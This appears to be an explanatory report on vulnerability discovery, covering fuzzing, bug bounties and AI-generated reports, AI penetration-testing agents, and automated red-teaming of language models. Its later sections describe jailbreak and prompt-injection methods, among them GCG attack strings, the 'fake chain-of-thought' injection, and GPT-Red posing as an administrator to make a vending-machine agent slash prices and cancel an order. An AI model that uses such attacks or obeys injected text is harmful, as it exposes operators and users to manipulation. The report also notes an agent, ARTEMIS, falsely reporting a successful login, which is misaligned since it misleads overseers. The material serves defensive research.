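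The oracle worked in this case. According to Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, Mozilla's existing fuzzer could detect the flaw when engineers gave it the right image, but it had never produced one. Isosceles suspects that whoever first found the flaw did so by reading the code, which would have taken unusual persistence. Attackers had also exploited an earlier flaw in the font library FreeType despite heavy fuzzing, but Isosceles says a better harness would have been enough to find that one.

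### The rising cost of each new flaw

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how much adding machines helps when a fuzzer has stopped finding anything. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Their largest set was 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, which they fuzzed in four six-hour runs each. A second set had 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, so they could measure how long it took to find.

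More machines find the same flaws proportionally faster. One machine took nearly six hours to make 166 of the runs on the OSS-Fuzz programs crash, and 512 machines would take under a minute. But each additional flaw found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. On the programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating the number of additional flaws found to the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation.

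Probability accounts for most of this. If a random input triggers flaw *i* with probability p_i, the expected number of distinct flaws after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n],

where the sum runs over all the flaws. A flaw with probability p takes about 1/p inputs to find. Imagine a program with flaws that random inputs trigger once in a thousand tries, once in ten thousand, and so on, each ten times rarer than the last. At 1,000 inputs a second, the first takes about a second, the fourth 17 minutes, the fifth nearly three hours and the sixth more than a day. With ten times as many machines, the tester would find the first five in a tenth of the time, but would add only one flaw to the total for any given period.

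Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google's fuzzer stops finding bugs on 25,000 machines. Google then runs it on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five new critical bugs. Once Google fixes those, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times in their recorded runs, as if every machine shared its discoveries instantly, so new finds would take more computing power in practice. The pattern also had exceptions. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, coverage suddenly began growing faster partway through, perhaps because an input had reached a new part of the program.

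The result applies to one fuzzer searching one program that doesn't change. New code brings new flaws, often ones that are easy to find, which is a good reason to keep fuzzing. A new harness or a better oracle can make a flaw that was practically impossible to find quite likely to be found, so once new finds become rare, changing the method will usually uncover more flaws than adding machines.

### AI bug-finders in long-fuzzed code

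In August 2023, Google began using language models to write new harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. These reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and found 26 bugs, SC Media reported. One bug, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google said that the harnesses written by people could not have found it, according to The Hacker News (2024). Its CVSS severity score was only 4.3 out of 10. Twenty-six bugs is few compared with OSS-Fuzz's total of 50,000, but the service could not have reached these before.

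AI can also find bugs that don't cause a crash, because a model that reads code can compare what the code does with what it should do. In 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits ran an AI-assisted search through 70 open-source codebases. The search found, among other things, that go-jose, a library for signing and encrypting data, could accept a forged signature, a flaw that a conventional fuzzer would have missed because the program appeared to work normally.

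The firm had counted 2,036 potential bugs, including reports that it or others closed during triage, and each one was a report someone had to check. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, less than a quarter, and had another 213 waiting. The accepted fixes are the strongest evidence, since a maintainer who accepts a fix has agreed that something needed changing.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest on prepared targets, the AI Cyber Challenge, to see whether machines could take over more of this work. Seven teams built systems that found, confirmed and patched bugs on their own, according to the abstract of *OSS-CRS* (2026) on the vulnerability database Vulners. The teams released their systems as open source, but in March 2026 all seven remained largely unusable.

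### AI agents against professional testers

Unlike these searches, the study by Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave people and machines the same task. They worked on a live university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see how far an intruder would get. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid ten professionals $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work. They also ran six existing AI agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models working in parallel, and a separate module checks their reports.

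ARTEMIS ran in two versions, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first 10. Each valid finding earned points for severity, from one for an informational finding to eight for a critical one, plus points for technical difficulty.

| Tester | Reports | Share valid | Severity points | Total score |
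|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-placed professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second-placed professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 90.0 |
| Third-placed professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex agent, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 38.6 |
| Last-placed professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Scored on severity alone, without the points for difficulty, ARTEMIS would still have come second, but the winner would have dropped to fourth. The winner had also studied the network from outside before the official start. Most of the existing agents did poorly, and three reported nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled.

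ARTEMIS made more false reports than the people did. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while two of the mixed version's 11 reports and five of the GPT-5 version's were wrong. In one case, the server sent ARTEMIS back to the login page after it tried a default password, but ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server had returned a success code. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the mistake at once.

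Trouble with graphical interfaces also caused ARTEMIS's most important miss. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, reported some minor misconfigurations in the same tool and moved on. Working through text sometimes helped, though. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional had given up on because modern browsers would not load its page.

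Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each one at least once, which suggests that it could exploit the flaws but had failed to identify where they were. With vaguer hints, it tended to report a less serious flaw on the same machine and stop there.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, against roughly $60 for a professional in the United States. The cheaper version cost about $18 an hour but came seventh, so the study doesn't show an agent beating most professionals at a third of the price.

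The professionals together found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, though none of them found more than 13 individually. Two of the flaws were found by most of the professionals, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A second tester therefore added a good deal, even when the first was excellent, and an agent that outperforms nine of the ten professionals individually has not matched their combined results.

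With ten people and a few agents, the exact ranking could easily have been different. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, and ten hours is short for work that usually takes a week or two. The agents also ran on models from 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

### What carries over to AI models

Testers can fuzz an AI model by varying a prompt, sending it, keeping the promising versions and repeating. But they can't guide this loop with code coverage, which makes fuzzing efficient in ordinary software, because a language model runs essentially the same code whether the prompt is harmless or dangerous. They need another measure of progress, such as a score for how close a reply came to breaking a rule. Flipping random bits also turns most sentences into gibberish, so a person or another language model has to write meaningful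 variations.

The lack of a crash signal is a bigger obstacle. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice fails as OpenSSL did with Heartbleed. It returns something it should have withheld and keeps running, so the tester has to rely on a fallible judge. Agents are easier to test because some of their failures leave a definite trace. For example, a program can check whether an agent sent a resignation letter without judging the wording. Automated testing should therefore be better at finding harmful actions than at finding bad advice.

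Random outputs make failures in AI systems harder to reproduce and fixes harder to confirm. A developer who receives a file that crashes ordinary software can usually run it again, fix the program, and run it once more to confirm the repair. An attack prompt that works on a chatbot once may fail on the next attempt, even if the model hasn't changed. If the prompt fails 100 times in a row after a fix, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

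Fixes are also less exact for AI systems than for ordinary software. The libwebp patch makes the library reject the malformed images that caused the overflow and still accept valid ones, whereas Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 also blocked some harmless requests. An attacker model may also keep finding close variants of a flaw that the developer thought it had fixed, while fixing a bug in ordinary software leaves a fuzzer with one fewer to find.

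The exponential growth in effort that Böhme and Falk calculated probably also applies to some automated attacks on AI. Their calculation assumes only that the tester keeps drawing inputs from the same source and that some flaws are much rarer than others. Those assumptions fit an attacker model with a fixed strategy, but they fit less well for a model that learns from its failures or a crowd whose members each try something different.

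## What have bug bounties for software found that staff did not?

Bug bounties are the best-documented case of a crowd searching for flaws, because the companies that run them record who reported each flaw and how much that person was paid. Many of these companies also use staff and automated tools to search the same software, so the records give some idea of what outsiders add.

### From report to payment

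A company that opens a bounty first publishes its scope, meaning the products and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google's bounty for open-source software covers the settings of Google's public repositories and the latest versions of the code in them, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Flaws closely tied to Google's cloud or AI products go to separate bounties. The code-hosting company GitHub generally does not pay for attacks that work only if the victim chooses to trust the attacker's material, for example by copying a malicious project. The same rule excludes prompt injection through content that a user chose to give an AI tool.

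A hunter who finds something in scope writes a report. The team behind curl, a free program for transferring data with perhaps thirty billion installations, has handled well over a thousand such reports. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, curl's maintainer, Stenberg, asks hunters to begin with a few sentences in their own words and to include a reproducer, a script the team can run to see the flaw. Even an imperfect patch also helps.

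Staff then triage the report, checking that the flaw is real, that it matters for security, and that nobody reported it earlier. A duplicate usually earns nothing. Browser makers also refuse to pay for some flaws that their own tools find at about the same time. Under Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020), the company had four days after a faulty code change to find the flaw itself before it owed an outsider a reward. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) lengthened this to seven days because duplicates had increased and some hunters were racing the company's internal tools. Under Google's 2024 rules for Chrome, fuzzing finds in code less than a week old rarely earned a reward, because Google's own fuzzers had often found them too. Hunters and internal tools therefore find many of the same flaws in new code, and a difference of a few days can determine who is credited.

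The reward depends mainly on severity. In July, GitHub (2026) replaced its reward ranges with fixed amounts and set higher amounts for hunters it invites based on their past reports.

| Severity | Public bounty | Invited hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

These prices work as severity weights. The public bounty pays as much for one critical flaw as for 40 low-severity ones, so in the earlier invented example, Team C would earn the same for its 40 low-severity flaws as Team D would for its one critical flaw.

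The last step is to fix the flaw and disclose it. Curl's team works out a patch with the hunter, then publishes an advisory when it releases the fixed version. Developers usually keep the details private until then, so attackers have less time to use them.

### Outsiders and staff on Chrome and Firefox

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounty results for two web browsers with the flaws listed as fixed in each browser's security advisories.

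| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost of a bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of fixed flaws that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

A quarter is a large share for outsiders to find in products with their own security teams, but it doesn't show that staff would have missed those flaws. A flaw that a hunter reports on Monday counts as a bounty find even if an internal fuzzer would have found it on Wednesday. The advisories may also leave out many flaws that staff caught before release, which would put the outsiders' share of all flaws found below a quarter.

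The evidence on cost is stronger. Network Computing quotes the researchers' estimate that a browser security developer cost about $150,000 a year, including $50,000 in overheads. The Chrome and Firefox bounty programs each cost about $190,000 a year. To match their cost per flaw, a developer would have had to find about 130 flaws a year in Chrome or 50 in Firefox.

Bounties are cheap partly because a company pays hunters nothing for a month of fruitless searching, whereas it would still have to pay its staff. Finifter and colleagues found that hunting rarely brought in as much as a full-time job, and that the typical recipient had earned only one reward. The total for Firefox also comes to exactly $3,000 per bounty, which suggests that it covers only the rewards and not the staff time spent on triage, including rejecting bad reports.

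Chrome's bounty produced more than two and a half times as many paid reports as Firefox's for about the same money. Chrome offered low typical rewards with a chance of a very large one, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. This doesn't show that the chance of a large reward draws more hunters, because the browsers also differed in other ways. Firefox had far more critical flaws, for instance, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to a difference in how the two browsers were built.

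The value of a report also depends on who would have found the flaw next. If staff would have, the bounty saved a little time, but if a criminal would have, it may have prevented an attack. Duplicate reports give some evidence of how likely an attacker was to find a flaw. When several hunters independently report the same one within weeks, an attacker who looks in the same place will probably find it too, whereas a flaw that only one person ever finds could have stayed hidden for years.

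So the flaws that nobody else finds may best show what outsiders add without being the most urgent to fix. A rare flaw can still matter a great deal, because a well-funded attacker may search for longer than any bounty hunter, as the attack on the iPhone through an image library suggests.

### Why a bounty needs new people

Eric Raymond's saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" is popular among open-source programmers. It means that if enough people look at a program, every bug will be easy for at least one of them to find. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in a paper of the same name, using the rewards that 35 public bounty programs had paid through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports and payments for many companies.

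Maillart and colleagues first looked at how a hunter's finds in a single bounty add up. The frequency of a hunter's k-th find fell in proportion to k^−1.85, so a tenth find was about 70 times rarer than a first. Rewards grew as a hunter found more, but too slowly to make up for this. To measure expected payoff, they multiplied the frequency of a k-th find by the average reward accumulated by then. This fell as k^−0.45, to about 35% of its starting value by the tenth find.

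Hunters do better by moving on to other bounties. Across all 35 bounties, the frequency fell only as k^−1.05 and the expected payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19. New bounties drew hunters away from old ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, each bounty launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing bounty that month. The typical bounty received most of its reports soon after launch. The rate then fell roughly as t^−0.4, so it dropped to about 40% of its earlier level with each tenfold increase in time.

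The number of flaws found in a bounty, however, grew slightly faster than the number of hunters (h), in proportion to h^1.10. Twice as many hunters went with about 2.1 times as many flaws. In fuzzing, by contrast, Böhme and Falk found that each additional flaw in a fixed time might require doubling the number of machines. Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each person finds the flaws that their particular skills and habits expose, then stops finding more. A second person has different habits and so can find flaws the first missed, unlike a second copy of a fuzzer, which searches in the same way as the first.

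The 1.10 figure is somewhat doubtful. The data consist of rewards, so they seem to leave out hunters who searched and found nothing. Counting only hunters who found at least one flaw would by itself make the number of flaws rise roughly in proportion to the number of hunters. Large companies with a lot of code also probably attract more hunters and have more flaws to find. A company that doubled its number of hunters might therefore gain much less than the formula implies. The decline in each hunter's finds is better supported, though some hunters may have left for a better-paying bounty when they could still have found more.

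The study supports a weaker form of Raymond's saying, that new people tend to find flaws the existing hunters have missed. This is a good reason to keep recruiting. The study can't show that a crowd will find all the bugs, because its data contain only those that somebody found. Heartbleed went unnoticed for years in widely used code that anyone could read, but using software is different from examining it, which is what a bounty pays people to do.

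Maillart and colleagues advised companies to put recruiting hunters who were new to a bounty ahead of keeping those who had already done well. They also warned that invitation-only bounties shrink the pool of hunters. Ten years later, AI-written reports have led several companies to do the opposite.

### AI joins the crowd

Outsiders were automating their searches well before AI agents. Google (2019) describes a scheme in which hunters write fuzzers for Chrome and Google runs them on its own machines. When a fuzzer finds a new flaw, its author gets the usual reward plus $1,000. Some fuzzers were still finding flaws years after hunters submitted them. Because the work is shared, these finds fit neither side of the usual comparison between crowds and internal testing.

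In 2025 XBOW, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, ranked high among the human hunters on HackerOne. This suggested that machines could produce reports that companies would accept. But the rank is weak evidence that XBOW finds flaws a good hunter would miss, because the ranking is based on accumulated reports and an agent can search many companies' products at once.

The crowd as a whole also earned more. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 the year before, according to heise online's *Google*. Total payments rose by 45%, while the number of researchers paid rose by 13%. The payments cover only reports that Google accepted, so they don't show how many worthless ones it received.

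The best-known complaint about worthless reports came from curl. During 2025 its bounty attracted more and more reports that people had generated with AI and apparently not checked, which Stenberg and others call "slop". etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* reported that the vast majority of the AI-generated reports were nonsense, and that curl's maintainers spent a lot of time establishing this. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send such reports. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for using AI, supported the decision. But Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to an article quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

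In March, curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, and Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, described receiving more reports of better quality. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, about 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, and nearly all the reports showed signs of AI. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg saying that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. If curl received one report a day and 15% were valid, it would find about 55 vulnerabilities a year, close to Stenberg's forecast of nearly 50 for 2026, which would be a record for curl.

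Curl had stopped paying bounties shortly before the slop disappeared, but it's hard to say how much that contributed, because AI models were improving at the same time. Stenberg polled other open-source projects, and dozens, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had seen the same change, which suggests that better models were an important cause.

### A scan that found 45 flaws, or five

Curl's experience with a scanner from Anthropic shows how much a scanner's results depend on what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner searches open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up. On November 5, 2026, it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, one of medium severity and 44 of low. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

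| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security importance | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

About 91% of the reports from Anthropic's scanner described a real problem, and about 11% described a vulnerability. Among the reports that curl received earlier in the year, about 43% described an ordinary bug. The scanner was therefore better than most reporters at finding defects and worse at judging whether they mattered. Curl had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the scanner's vulnerability rate. The one completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

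Many AI-assisted finds involve combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use, and Stenberg thinks these finds are barely worth treating as security problems. But in September an Anthropic researcher, Luna Tong, had used the same scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. A malicious server could in principle use it to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Curl rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack would need so many conditions to hold, but the team still released its next version two weeks early. That report probably mattered more to curl's users than all 45 in November.

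Anthropic is not part of the curl project, so these findings count as automated discoveries by an outsider, even though the maintainers invited the second batch. Stenberg says that curl received hundreds of reports in the months before November, and that all of them involved AI to some extent. Curl's reports can therefore no longer be used to compare outsiders working without AI to automated tools.

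### Google's freeze and the rules that came before it

Google's open-source bounty had a different problem from curl's. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google complained in March of a surge of AI-generated reports. Some included invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes that had little effect on security or were in code that never runs. Google began asking for stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz or a patch that the project had already accepted, according to daily.dev. It also stopped rewarding some less important flaws.

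These measures weren't enough, and on October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products this bounty covers, which include the programming language Go. It said that the "vast majority" of the automated reports were invalid, but published no count. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the bad submissions had overwhelmed both Google's engineers and the projects' maintainers. The bounty still accepts reports about the supply chain (how software is built and distributed), and Google has promised an update in early 2027.

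Slop had practically disappeared at curl by spring but was still growing at Google in October. Money may partly explain the difference, since Google was offering up to $31,337 for a report and curl was offering nothing. The two may also classify reports differently. Google might call an accurate report of a harmless mistake "invalid", while Stenberg, who objects to calling such reports slop, might call it "just a bug".

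Google has not publicly reported such trouble with the validity of its own tools' findings. Keverenge notes that PageBreak, an AI agent that Google runs on its own web applications, has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another person's browser. The difference may be that a company running an agent on its own products also has to check the agent's false reports, so it has good reason to filter them first. An outsider can send a hundred unchecked reports with almost no effort and collect a reward if one is right.

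Other companies have tried to discourage bad reports. Mozilla now pays only for reports with a simple test case that its staff can reproduce. GitHub, which says it welcomes AI tools, requires hunters to check the output and show what an attacker could achieve. Since July, GitHub has let hunters with no track record send at most four reports while they establish one. A hunter can join its better-paid private bounty with one critical finding, two of high severity, four of medium or seven of low.

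Some bounties have stopped paying. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for open-source projects, paused its payouts. As a result, Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, lost its rewards. HackerOne said that open-source projects could not fix bugs as fast as they were being discovered, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Intel has also suspended its paid bounty, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that Chrome has cut its rewards for individual bugs, but that Google still expects its total payments across all its bounties to rise in 2026.

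### Triage becomes the limit

More hunters mean more confirmed vulnerabilities only until reports arrive faster than staff can check them. Suppose a team has C hours a week for triage, each report takes t hours to check, and a share v of the reports is valid. With a full queue, the team will confirm Cv/t vulnerabilities a week, however many reports are waiting.

With 30 hours a week and three hours per report, the team can check ten reports a week. If 15% are valid, it will confirm an average of 1.5 vulnerabilities a week, spending 20 hours of checking on each. If the number of reports doubles to twenty and the quality stays the same, the team will still confirm 1.5, and its backlog will grow by ten reports a week. Some of those unread reports will describe real vulnerabilities. If the valid share falls to 5%, each confirmed vulnerability will take 60 hours of checking, and paying staff for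 that time could easily cost more than the reward.

The new rules are meant to lower t or raise v in the formula. A working reproducer reduces t, because staff can run it instead of reasoning through pages of text. Stenberg says that AI models now often write good ones, although their reports are still much too long. Limits on newcomers raise v, since people with a record of valid reports are more likely to send another. But those limits conflict with Maillart and colleagues' advice, because newcomers are the most likely to look at the software differently. GitHub's allowance of four submissions is a compromise that still lets a newcomer with one good find report it.

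However, AI may be making newcomers more alike. Maillart and colleagues' argument for large crowds depends on each person searching in a different way. If a thousand hunters give similar instructions to the same few models, they may search more like a thousand copies of a fuzzer than like a thousand people. Nobody has yet measured this in bounty data the way Maillart and colleagues measured earlier crowds, but there are signs of it. Mozilla has seen more duplicates. Stenberg assumes that if Anthropic hadn't scanned curl, someone else with a capable model would have reported the same problems. Each time curl announces a fix, many researchers run it through their models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

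This would make outside reports less distinctive but more urgent. If many hunters can find a flaw with a widely available model, a criminal can too, so it matters more than before how quickly the developer's staff fix the flaw after the first report. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, claims that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI has found both inside and outside the company, and that this is affecting Android's security fixes. If so, replacing hunters with internal agents would get rid of many bad reports, but staff would still have to repair the real flaws.

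Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI have together provided $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers sort through AI-generated reports. To get help from the crowd, the curl project has asked hunters since October 26, 2026 to post reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can dispute the severity, improve the patch or look for related mistakes. Over 90% of curl's reports in recent years fell below high severity, so most of its triage now happens in public. Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them somewhat longer to use a flaw before the fix reaches users. Stenberg accepts that risk for the less severe flaws because the maintainers can't keep up on their own.

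## How does automated attack testing of an AI model work?

A language model has no readable code that explains its answers, so a tool that attacks one usually has to send it a prompt, examine the response and try something else. By contrast, many of the AI tools that now send reports to curl can read its source code.

### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most such attacks, including those that people write by hand, as a loop of four steps:

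1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score them by running them on the target and rating the results.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the candidates, or the attacker itself, in light of the scores, and start again.

The score works best if it measures partial progress, such as how close a response came to the goal. If every failure scores zero, the attacker gets no more guidance than the fuzzers that missed the libwebp flaw. A tester with more access to the target can also measure the probability the target assigned to the response the attacker wanted.

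Gradient methods calculate how a small change to each part of the prompt would raise that probability. GCG, the method that adds a computed string of characters to a request, uses this calculation to suggest replacements for parts of the string, then tries them and keeps the best. It typically makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, about 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. The calculation requires the model's internal parameters, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

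Search methods need only the target's responses. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model called the mutator reads a selection of past attempts and writes a new one. A second model scores the result and writes a comment on it, and a database keeps the promising attempts for the next round, like a fuzzer's queue. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a search of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They found 47 vulnerabilities, while AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, found 23 on the same budget.

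Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session, showing it the target's response and a score after each one. They ran 32 sessions for each test case and adjusted the attacker's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This training takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can use what it learned on new targets.

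### The tendency to repeat one attack

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write half a million test questions for a chatbot. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text then checked the replies. About 3.7% of the questions, 18,444 in total, drew an offensive reply.

Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writer with reinforcement learning, after which more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often worked. Training made the question-writer more than ten times as successful per question, yet it may have exposed fewer distinct flaws, because repeating a trick earned the same reward as finding a new one. Penalising the question-writer for straying too far from its original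 style of writing limited the repetition, but a stronger penalty also meant fewer offensive replies.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI split the task in two to find attacks that were both varied and successful. They had a language model generate a long list of goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker to pursue those goals over several attempts, rewarding it for differing from its earlier attacks. They multiplied the parts of the reward, so a successful attack that copied an earlier one earned little. For example, a success score of 1 and a variety score of 0.05 give a product of 0.05, while scores of 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.35.

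The table shows some of their results for jailbreaks on GPT-4 Turbo. Higher variety scores mean that the attacks were less alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Penalised for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

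The new method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks scored much higher on variety. These scores are only a rough guide. Beutel and colleagues noticed that the attacks in the third row looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher scores. *DiveR-CT* (2024), another study of automated red-teaming, reports that rewarding attacks for differing from past ones encourages variety at first but becomes less effective as training continues.

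### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI described in July 2026, can run the whole attack loop within one session. It has a terminal for writing files and running code, and a tool that sends a draft attack to the target. The tool reports what the target did and can include a judge's feedback. OpenAI also tested an attacker without GPT-Red's training and found that, for the same number of queries, drafts that built on earlier ones succeeded more often than independent attempts. The advantage was clearest when the attacker had many queries.

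OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, learn at the same time. Each round has six steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web for a user, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses what the attacker may alter, usually a single item such as a web page or an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete files.
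3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one final attack.
4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, and these earn a reward of zero.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. The program scores both models and adjusts them accordingly.

The zero reward in step 4 keeps the attacks realistic. A criminal might control the text of a web page but not how the defender's search tool works. Without the checks, GPT-Red could learn to succeed by altering things no real attacker could reach.

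The rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker has to achieve its harmful goal, while the defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task. A defender that refused to read any emails would be safe from malicious ones, but it would fail the task and lose the reward. The rewards are more often symmetric for direct prompt injections, where a program can often check whether the defender broke a particular rule.

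In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were generally better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. OpenAI also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. That attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against other models and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

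Self-play against a single defender often led to the same narrowing, so OpenAI used many defenders, including some especially resistant to particular kinds of attack. A trick that beat one defender might fail on the next, which encouraged the attacker to find weaknesses specific to each model. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. This is good evidence that the attacker was adapting to its targets, though it doesn't show how many different strategies it had.

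### What GPT-Red found

An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct prompt injection that OpenAI calls the "fake chain-of-thought" attack. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The attack imitates this reasoning, and the target treats the attacker's text as its own. According to OpenAI, these attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red later used the same idea in indirect injections.

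This is the clearest case in OpenAI's account of an automated attacker finding a new method rather than rewording an old one. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who were not on the GPT-Red team, found the same attack at about the same time. OpenAI could therefore have learned of it from outsiders, but its own attacker could also produce thousands of training examples.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack worked on a live system that was not part of GPT-Red's training, although few outside attackers would have such a close simulation to practise on.

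### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning that produced GPT-5.6, alongside ordinary tasks. It sorted one set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some tasks from training, including all prompt injections in agentic coding, where a model works on software with little supervision.

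| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | It resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of training | It resisted more than half in every group, and 89% in the best |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 contest | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | None succeeded |

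GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the contest scenarios, which OpenAI had not used in training. The figure for GPT-5.6, under 4%, is an average over attempts rather than a share of scenarios, so the drop probably overstates the improvement. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success. However, the test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should have a harder time.

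A more serious limitation is that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had already trained on. The low success rate shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red in unfamiliar scenarios. A different attacker, or a new version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6, might find weaknesses that GPT-Red tends to miss. OpenAI expects stronger models to help it train stronger attackers.

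GPT-5.6 became safer, and OpenAI says that this did not affect its general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

### Why replaying old attacks is weak evidence

When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, an automated grader recorded one success. A person checked that result and found the grader was wrong, so none of the attacks had worked.

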